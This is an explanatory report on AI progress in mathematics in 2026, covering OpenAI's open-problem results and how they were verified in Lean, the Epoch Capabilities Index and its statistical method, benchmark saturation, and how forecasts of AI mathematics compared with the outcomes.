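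On the day of the August release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%, which is close to Tao's estimate for the Erdős problems. If that is right and every failure also cost $2,000, each solution cost $100,000. In October OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, which largely answers Willison's criticism. But the total doesn't show which problems the model failed on, so outsiders can't calculate separate rates for easy and hard ones.

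OpenAI's three-hour figure is an average for problems with a result and leaves out the roughly 3,600 without one. If each of those also took three hours, the model used 12,000 hours in total, or about 51 per full solution. At Leech and colleagues' $100 to $1,000 per attempt, a full solution would have cost $1,700 to $17,000. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra cost $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős, including failed attempts. The true October cost could be higher, because failed attempts often used more computation than successful ones in tests by Epoch AI and First Proof.

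How much people guided the model is harder to judge. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American, which contrasts October's single agent with the swarm of 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes. A single prompt leaves little room for steering, but it can contain a hint, such as which method to try or whether to look for a counterexample. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Those ten also come with summaries of the model's attempts rather than its full reasoning records. For the other 362 results, readers have to trust OpenAI's description.

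Contamination in the ordinary sense can't affect a problem that nobody has solved. But a problem thought to be open may have a forgotten solution in the literature, as several Erdős problems did. This is implausible for the famous problems in the October release but quite possible for some of the obscure ones.

Unpublished work is another possible source, and became the subject of a dispute in September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Its agents had a solution 88 hours after the first of them started.

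Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he says, OpenAI did not answer. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The dates mean the model could have been trained on the sessions, but they are not evidence that it was. The rumour may have helped either way, because a team with good reason to think a problem is solvable can justify spending millions of dollars on it.

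The same internal model produced the October results, so the unanswered question about its training data applies to them too. It is less of a concern for those results, because users are unlikely to have typed nearly finished solutions to many of the 372 problems into Codex.

### What a Lean proof settles

None of these four criticisms is about whether the mathematics is correct, which is all a Lean proof establishes. Such a proof does make unreported failures less important, because a theorem that a model proves on its five-hundredth attempt is as true as one it proves on the first, whereas a lucky guess at a FrontierMath answer would earn an undeserved point. The success rate, the cost, the amount of human help and the origin of the ideas remain as uncertain as before.

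A person must still check the formal statements, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for the whole October release. The statement of the zeta function result is easy to check because it is nine lines long and uses the standard definition in Lean's mathematical library. No one could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but it is still usable because a reader needs only to check the statement and trust Lean's kernel for the rest.

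About 216 of the 372 results came without a complete Lean proof. Binder estimates that writing a proof in Lean costs $940 on average, compared with $110 for finding it, although the $110 figure is based on only nine problems. At $940 each, the missing Lean proofs would cost about $200,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. Difficulty is a likelier obstacle than money, because some proofs rely on theorems that nobody has yet written in Lean, and others may contain gaps.

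Tao was more concerned about what happens to correct proofs. In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he warned that mathematics could go from a scarcity of proofs to an overload, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Besides finding proofs, mathematicians have to understand them, explain them and work them into textbooks and wider theories. Two months later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in an evening. Binder estimates that an ordinary paper takes 0.37 years of full-time research, so the release would represent about 270 years of one mathematician's work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas once they understood them.

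### Benchmarks score last season's models

The most striking results of 2026 came from systems that had no published benchmark score because public benchmarks mostly test models that anyone can use. Benchmarks occasionally include unreleased models, such as the pre-release Astra on FrontierMath Erdős.

In August, The Decoder reported that Astra could not solve any of the six open Millennium Prize problems and described them as out of reach for AI. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change that. A month later, a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved one of the six (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the effort used 10,000 agents. OpenAI had changed both the model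 and the amount of computation, so we can't tell from this result alone which mattered more.

The October results suggest that the model was responsible, since most of them took one agent a few hours. The best test would be to give Astra the same 4,000 problems with the same prompts. FrontierMath Erdős allows a partial comparison. Of the 17 problems solved there by the end of October, Astra had solved five, while OpenAI's release contained solutions to many. But the internal model may have had more attempts at these problems or larger budgets.

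The gap between OpenAI's internal and released models is short in calendar time. OpenAI announced the ten results by an internal version of Astra at the start of August and released Astra in September, by which time it was already training the successor. That model had solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, and OpenAI was still working on its release on 6 October. The strongest OpenAI model that First Proof could test in its third batch, in early October, was therefore at least a month behind the company's best.

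Opening the leaderboards to internal models would be of limited help. Astra had solved all but one of the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so its successor could solve at most one more there, however much better it was.

### AI in the acknowledgements of preprints

Another way to track progress is by how often mathematicians report using AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August the share was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

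Part of the increase may come from mathematicians disclosing their use of AI more often. More than 3,000 have signed the Leiden Declaration, which asks researchers to be open about their use of AI tools. A mathematician who used a model in both April and August but acknowledged it only in August would raise the count without having changed how they work. The 6% is firmer evidence, because even if every acknowledgement in April had been for a substantial contribution, the share of such papers would still have grown by half in four months.

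This measure won't reach a ceiling soon, and it has no answer key to correct. However, it tracks how widely people use AI more than how able the best models are. Most mathematicians have access only to released models, and a paper from August may describe work done in spring, so the acknowledgements lag even further behind internal models than the benchmarks do. The measure also counts gains in routine work. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told followers that a day with GPT-5.5 Pro had replaced weeks of such work.

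### Fifty times the usual pace

In December, Binder used his ranking of open problems to measure how fast mathematicians and AI were solving them. He compared the number solved between 1975 and 2025 with the number solved since May 2026.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
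| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in about six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Across the top 300, 95 were resolved, which would have taken 27 years at the old rate of about 3.5 a year. By this measure, mathematics sped up about fiftyfold, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would make research ten times faster.

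The figure for the top ten looks exceptional, but Binder acknowledges that it may be luck. If every problem in the top 300 were equally likely to be solved, five or more of the top ten would be solved about 18% of the time.

Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes Binder's breakdown of the 95 problems, in which AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88 and people alone solved seven. The breakdown groups joint work with AI's own work, as Epoch AI recommends for its own "human + AI" label. Seven is twice the usual number for a year. That could be chance, but the count may also be inflated by recent claims, which specialists have had less time to refute. Binder argues that the record would stand even if several of the proofs turned out to be wrong.

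The speed-up also depends on the starting date. Binder counts from May, when the run of successes began, but the passage about the 88 and the seven describes the same 95 as the total for 2026. Spread over eleven months instead of six, they give a speed-up of about thirtyfold, still three times Amodei's prediction.

Unlike a benchmark, this measure includes results from internal models and can't be saturated soon, because new problems move up the ranking as others are solved. But it counts only successes, so a rise could reflect better models, more attempts or larger budgets. With the same model, a company that tried every problem on the list in 2026 would solve more problems than a company that tried only ten the year before. At a pace of 32 of the top 100 problems in six months, a two-month delay in releasing a model corresponds to about eleven solutions to the most-studied problems in mathematics.

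## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

Models improve so quickly that each test separates them only briefly before it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to stay useful for longer than any single test. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other fields into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a way to compare students who sat different exams.

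### An ability, a difficulty and a slope

The method gives each AI model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

which traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula for the current version of the index. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

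A test's slope determines how fast scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. For a model's score to rise from 20% to 80%, its ability must increase by about 35 points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) but only 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

To see how the method links models that never took the same test, suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 120.

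| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 73% |

Turning the formula round, a score of p puts a model ln(p/(1 − p))/α points above the test's difficulty.

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 120.
2. Model B's 88% puts it 20 points above the easy test, at 140.
3. Model B's 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below that test, so the hard test has a difficulty of 150.
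4. Model C's 73% puts it 10 points above the hard test, at 160.

Model C is therefore 40 points better than A. This comparison depends entirely on B's scores. If B had scored 92% on the easy test by luck, C's estimated lead over A would grow by 4.5 points.

Real data contain many such links, which also make it possible to estimate the slopes. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Their fit uses no release dates or company names, so the steady rise in ability they found over time is not built into the method.

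### What happens near the ceiling

With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, and a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points. One extra correct answer on a nearly saturated test could therefore reflect a large gain or luck. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for test writers. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models sharply but only over a narrow range of ability. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

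The mathematics version of the index still uses Ho and colleagues' original technique, least squares, which finds the abilities that minimize the squared prediction errors. A test's influence on a model's estimated ability depends on the square of the curve's steepness at the model's score. A test on which the model scores 98% has about 1/160 of the influence it would have at 50%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so that test now has little influence on Astra's estimate, which depends mostly on the mathematics tests where its score is not close to 100%.

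The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation only while somebody keeps supplying harder tests, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called it "saturation-proof". Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored 95% on every test would get no index value.

The published uncertainty is already growing at the top of the scale, based on data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

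| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

Saturation probably explains only part of the widening. Epoch measures every model relative to the two fixed models, so intervals also widen as scores get further from GPT-5's 150.

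Very new tests have the opposite problem. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is also flat, so Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how hard these tests are.

### What a faulty test does to the fit

The formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%, but errors in the answer key can make that impossible. Suppose that 44% of a test's problems can never earn a point, roughly the share that Epoch's audit found faulty in the private part of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. If the test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 160 and 180 would score 73% and 95% without the faulty problems, but 41% and 53% with them. From the lower scores, the formula would estimate their abilities at 146 and 151, a gap of 5 points instead of 20.

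The full index limits this damage because it estimates each model's ability from its other scores too. Much of the error then goes into the estimates for the faulty benchmark, making its difficulty too high and its slope too shallow. One faulty test among 41 probably matters little, but it matters more in the mathematics version, which has far fewer tests.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent extension of the index, suggests giving each benchmark its own ceiling, so that a plateau below 100% is no longer mistaken for extreme difficulty. But if the ceiling is estimated from the scores, real difficulty could be mistaken for a ceiling when the remaining problems are sound and the models have reached the limit of their abilities.

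### The mathematics version

To calculate a model's Math-ECI, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. In September 2026, Epoch gave Astra a record Math-ECI of 170 and a general score of 166. Astra therefore does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, although Fable 5.1's general score was two points lower than Astra's.

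Anthropic's Claude models have usually done better at software than their general scores predict and worse at mathematics, the reverse of Astra's pattern. The mathematics gap may be closing. In May, Epoch found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

The Math-ECI can show that Astra is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at other things. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. If all models suddenly improved at mathematics alone, their mathematics scores would climb steeply relative to their general ability. The general fit would then assign the mathematics tests steeper slopes, so most of the extra progress wouldn't show up in the index.

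### How much a few points mean

Since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress. On a test with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty equal to a model's index score, two more index points would raise the model's result from 50% to 55%.

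A two-point gap is also probably smaller than the uncertainty in either score, judging by the intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, because part of the uncertainty comes from the scale itself and would move all the top models' scores up or down together.

Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It compares the index with one outside measure, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

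*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ points. Ho and colleagues' own checks give the objection some support. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, it fitted the scores about as well, but the two shapes imply different distances between models that score near 0 or 100% on a test. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models that are far apart than for showing that one jump was twice as large as another.

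Models can also rank differently on a particular kind of work than they do on the index. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has an index of 157, against 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro, yet First Proof's reviewers rated Humanize, which used Kimi K3, below GPT-5.2 Pro. This could be due to a weak harness or to chance, since the two models' intervals overlap. Kimi K3 may also have been optimised for benchmarks, and Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively.

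### Detecting an acceleration

Scores on a single test rise fastest in the middle of the S-curve even when ability grows steadily, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up. An index that removes the curve could show this. Ho and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which models began to improve twice as fast in 2027. They fitted the index to the simulated scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' index scores and compared the slopes on either side. When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected the change within two to three months.

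The method also produced many false positives. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected all of them, only about 23% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

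On real data they found a bend in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of two. Epoch's later analysis compares types of model instead of searching for a bend. Scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, and 6 points a year for the others. The two methods place the change five months apart, but both show progress roughly doubling in speed.

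The index shows no second acceleration in 2026. Epoch's straight-line trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicts a score of about 166 for mid-September, and Astra scored 166. Yet by Binder's count, AI and mathematicians were by then solving well-known open problems many times faster than before.

If unsolved problems behave like a very hard test, steady progress on the index would produce a sudden surge of solutions. At the bottom of a test's S-curve, where a model solves almost nothing, a gain of x points on the index multiplies the test score by about e^(αx), where α is the test's slope. A year's gain of 14 points triples the score on a test with WeirdML's slope and multiplies it by 19 on one with ARC-AGI's. The index also omits the unreleased models behind many of the mathematical results and could largely miss an acceleration confined to mathematics, so it is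 weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Why scores rise together

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in unrelated fields. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may work on many fields separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and make sure every release improves on all of them. Or models may have an underlying general ability, similar to IQ in people.

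The answer affects what we can infer from a high index about new mathematics. A general ability should carry over to problems unlike anything in the training data, but gains from separate work on each field might not. Epoch has some evidence of carry-over, because models have improved at puzzles from a game that it keeps secret and that companies probably never trained them on. However, this is only one game, and its puzzles may resemble tasks that companies do train for.

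One number doesn't fully describe a model's abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities instead of one, which predicts left-out scores better. It puts FrontierMath on the same axis as chemistry and biology tests, so even four numbers don't isolate mathematics. It also has scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of models and tests. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated runs produced different sets of axes.

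### Running out of tests that models fail

Evaluators also use benchmarks to show what a model cannot do. AI companies' safety policies rely partly on these upper bounds, because a model that fails every test of a dangerous capability is unlikely to have it. A saturated test gives no upper bound, and some evaluators argue that unsaturated tests are running out. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours but could not rule out 60 hours. Anthropic's own tests for one high-risk level were also saturated, so it asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague, and they said it could not.

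Evaluators could build harder tests, but the cost rises with the length of the tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars. A test can also take so long to build that models saturate it before it is finished. Evaluators could instead measure how much AI speeds up people's work, consult experts or send auditors into AI companies. Those studies can take months, and audits depend on the public trusting the auditors.

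Another reply is that the tests may be working correctly. No valid test can show that a model lacks an ability it has, and a harder test would only delay the same result.

Using unsolved problems is an easier way to make mathematics tests hard, because nobody has to establish how long people take to solve them. But a model that fails an unsolved problem isn't necessarily worse than human mathematicians, who have failed it too. The bound can also depend on the budget, as Astra's extra solutions on FrontierMath Erdős showed.

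Even success on such problems leaves many other abilities unmeasured. Proving theorems is like playing chess in some ways, since both use intuition to guide a search through moves with exact rules. A model could prove theorems better than every mathematician and still fail at work whose results people can't check as clearly.

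## Forecasts of AI mathematics compared with results

Benchmarks also give forecasters something definite to predict. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 were close, but most forecasts for 2026 were much too low. Epoch AI's corrections to the test explain a large part of the error, and faster progress in the models explains more of it. Forecasts about unsolved problems, which have no answer key to correct, were even further off.

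### What forecasters expected

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 participants. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel that August. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened.

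Traders on Manifold bet play money on similar questions, in markets such as *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Another Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, uses a question copied from that survey. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra also published predictions in January and scored them seven months later in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

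| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Dec 2024 | Navier–Stokes, Sep 2026 | – |
| 40% on Tiers 1–3 by end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | about Jan 2025 | 40.7% | v1 |
| Tiers 1–3 saturated by end of 2030 (23% of LEAP experts, 6% of the public) | 2025 | 94% by Sep 2026 | v2 |
| 32% on Tiers 1–3 by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | from Aug 2025 | 94% by Sep 2026 | v2 |
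| About 70% on Tiers 1–3 in first half of 2026 (Epoch AI) | by Oct 2025 | 50%, then 87% | v1, then v2 |
| Tier 4 most likely at 10–20% by end of 2025 (Manifold) | Oct 2025 | 18.8% | v1 |
| 95% on FrontierMath in 2031 (Manifold) | Oct 2025 | 94% by Sep 2026 | v2 |
| 20% chance that AI writes a paper fit for a top journal in 2026 (Cotra) | Jan 2026 | Met "in spirit" by Aug 2026, in her view | – |
| 4% chance of 90% or more on Tier 4 by end of 2026 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 97.6% in Sep 2026 | v2 |

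Events with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so that forecast alone proves little. But almost all the misses were in the same direction. They also share a cause, the speed of progress in 2026, so they are closer to one large surprise than to seven separate mistakes.

### Two errors that cancelled out

The AI Digest median for 2025 was less than a percentage point off, but the participants had to start from a misleading baseline. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, and two thirds of the participants answered after that. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored only about 10%. Forecasters who started from 24% therefore overestimated models' ability at the start of the year and underestimated how much they would improve during it, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

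Shorter forecasts made later in the year had a better baseline. In October 2025, traders gave even odds that the best Tier 4 score by the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%, and it was 18.8%. They also gave a 4% chance that a model would pass 80% on FrontierMath that year, and none did. Metaculus, another forecasting site, had asked 293 people *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, which resolved to no. One reason listed there against a high score was that "error rate is probably 10%".

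### How much the corrections explain

When Todd joined LEAP, the best new model was GPT-5, which scored 25% on Tiers 1–3. He forecast 32% by the end of 2026, a rise of seven points. The actual rise by September was 69 points. Epoch has run GPT-5 on both versions of the test, so we can roughly estimate how much of that rise came from the change of version. The version 2 figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* and *GPT-5.2* and evidently refer to Tiers 1–3.

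| Model and test | Score | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, version 1, 100,000 tokens | 25% | – | – |
| GPT-5, version 1, 1,000,000 tokens | 29% | +4 | Larger budget |
| GPT-5, version 2 | 55% | +26 | Corrected problems |
| GPT-5.2, version 2 | 67% | +12 | Better model |
| Best model of September 2026, version 2 | 94% | +27 | Better models |

Better models account for 39 of the 69 points, corrections to the test for 26, and the budget for four. On a corrected test, GPT-5 would already have exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 when he made it.

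The division is approximate. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so part of the four points was probably chance. Epoch AI found that a higher reasoning setting added about two points, which may be included in the 26. The division also depends on the order of the steps, because a stronger model solves more of the repaired problems and so gains more from the repairs. If the best model of September 2026 had taken version 1 and solved 94% of the 162 problems known to be sound, but none of the faulty ones, it would have scored about 52%. Measured that way, the corrections added up to 41 points.

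Todd's forecast of 32% would have been too low even without the corrections. The best score on version 1 passed that figure in 2025 and reached 50% in March 2026, so he would have missed by at least 18 points instead of 62.

Burnham estimated that GPT-5 couldn't solve more than 50% of FrontierMath, however many attempts it made. After Epoch repaired the problems, the model scored 55% in a single run, so the limit he found was largely due to flaws in the test.

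Epoch's own projection of about 70% in the first half of 2026 was too high for version 1 of FrontierMath and too low for version 2. The highest version 1 score that Epoch announced was 50%, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Fable 5 on version 2 in June. Errors in version 1 had lowered the scores Epoch extrapolated from, so its projection would have been even lower for a model that could solve only the sound problems on that version, and higher for version 2.

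### Models that improved faster than expected

Anthropic's models give a cleaner measure of progress because Epoch tested two of them on the same corrected version of Tier 4, so corrections to the test cannot explain the difference in their scores. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 5%, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 88%.

Todd gives two reasons why he expected slower progress. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. The new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when scores are low, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

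The second mistake shows in his own numbers. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, steady progress adds equal amounts to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. That quantity is −1.10 at 25% and 3.48 at 97%. The end of 2026 was a quarter of the way from August 2025 to the end of 2030, so steady progress towards his 2030 forecast would have given

−1.10 + (3.48 + 1.10)/4 ≈ 0.05

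which corresponds to a score of 51%. His forecast of 32% fitted his forecast for 2030 only if progress was slow until 2026 and then much faster.

Larger budgets matter more for open problems than they did for GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Astra solved two of Bloom's Erdős problems at first and five with extra spending, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. Someone who correctly forecast a single model's ability could still have underestimated what a company would achieve with it.

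### A market on a test that was about to change

Manifold's Tier 4 market moved little between February and 9 May 2026. On both dates, traders put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%, and the median forecast rose only from about 64% to 68%. In the meantime, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38%. One trader called this "lowkey insane", although another admitted to having probably overreacted.

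Two days after that May snapshot, Epoch announced the first findings of its error review. Faulty problems had probably been holding Tier 4 scores below about 60%, yet traders had given a 73% chance to scores of 60% or above. They seem to have assumed that the test was sound, as most people did.

Under the market's rules, a revised Tier 4 of "comparable difficulty" would replace the old one, so a bet on 90% was partly a bet that Epoch would find and fix the errors. GPT-5.5, which was already available, scored about 75% on the corrected problems, a higher score than traders had expected from any model by December.

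By mid-June, after the correction and the release of Fable 5, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave a 98.9% chance of a Tier 4 score of 80% or more. Five weeks earlier, the other market had given 16%. Almost all of that change reflected a model's recent score of 88% rather than forecasting. Metaculus annulled its own Tier 4 question in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, leaving the predictions unscored. The most likely reason is the change of version.

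### Litt, Tao and Borcherds

Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who later joined the board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, discussed AI's limits in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from around January 2026. He said the open problems that AI had solved were about as hard as easy or middling Olympiad problems. He expected AI to settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and ideally spent a few hours on. He thought existing models might already settle some, given a million attempts each.

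Litt's forecast was correct but far too modest. In October, OpenAI's model obtained results on 9% of about 4,000 open problems, mostly from a single prompt.

He had also described the models as uneven, saying they were good at inequalities and optimisation, but in algebraic geometry mostly looked for a nearby result and added one or two steps. When asked to search for interesting examples in that field, they failed "basically" every time. Six months later AI found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which belongs to algebraic geometry, and helped describe the 2-adic absolute Galois group in number theory, the other field where he had called the models weak. The models are still uneven, since Bloom still knew of no interesting AI result in category theory.

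Litt thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. Good mathematical research wouldn't surprise him once they could write software on that scale, but the mathematics came first. In April 2026, according to Todd, a model could complete software tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. A month later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

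In January, Litt said that models hadn't really solved any problem that required creativity. By September, in the remark that Adamczewski and Bloom quoted, he emphasized the difficulty of finding the right lemmas to prove. The later point is much more compatible with AI being good at proofs.

In interviews that Epoch AI published around FrontierMath's launch in 2024, Terence Tao was asked about AI doing mathematical research without human help within three or four years. "I don't see that happening," he answered, because people would first need long experience of working with AI. He thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone funded it like the Manhattan Project. He also said the models of the time were bad at learning from a failed approach.

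Whether his forecast was wrong depends on what counts as research. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about 18 months after he made it, but people still choose most of the problems and work out what the answers mean. The interviewers had asked him about automating most of mathematics. That hasn't happened, and the three to four years in his forecast aren't over.

Tao correctly predicted the direction of some changes but underestimated their speed. He expected that in about five years mathematicians would explain a proof to an assistant that helped to formalise it. Two years later, 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had complete Lean proofs. He also imagined researchers testing a million statements at once to see which were true, and a run on 4,000 problems is a small version of that. By the summer of 2026 he was worried about how mathematicians would absorb so many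 proofs.

Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed in the same interviews that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", but he was nearly certain only that it would happen within a century. He gave little weight to mathematicians who said that AI would never really understand the subject. Strong chess players had told him the same about computers and chess 20 or 30 years earlier.

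By March 2026, predictions had come to vary widely. *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) presents Litt's and Tao's views alongside Kyler Siegel's framework for a future with mathematical superintelligence.

### How long Epoch expected its tests to last

In October 2025, Burnham concluded from his repeated runs that "FrontierMath isn't dead yet", though he found Epoch's projection of 70% by mid-2026 believable. In the interview with Litt, Burnham's colleague Anson Ho said that on the current trend FrontierMath would probably be saturated by the end of "next year", meaning 2026 if they spoke in December 2025 or 2027 if they spoke in January 2026. Models saturated it by September or October 2026, so Ho's forecast was too late either way, though it was closer than almost all of those in the surveys.

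Burnham had changed his position by May, when he called the classic format of such tests obsolete. Epoch AI now expects its tests to lose their usefulness over time. When it released FrontierMath Erdős, it warned that solutions would eventually end up in training data.

### Old techniques or new ideas

One reason to doubt the forecasts of rapid progress was that a test with known answers might not require new ideas. Todd, for example, thought there might be a large gap between solving FrontierMath's problems and having "genuinely novel insights", and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He now calls that estimate "woefully off". In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to what happened. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

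The results of 2026 do not rule out a narrower objection, that AI may solve hard problems by recombining known techniques without building new theory, meaning concepts that other mathematicians go on to use. Some of the evidence fits this objection. Three systems in First Proof solved a problem by adapting a published proof, and Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture was a short calculation that people had missed for six decades.

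Recombination is a hard standard to apply, however. Litt himself described a continuum, in which a new technique might be a combination of a hundred known things. He said models hadn't shown the philosophies and analogies that guide mathematicians, but then wondered whether these were just a compressed form of everything a person had read, which would mean that people also recombine known ideas.

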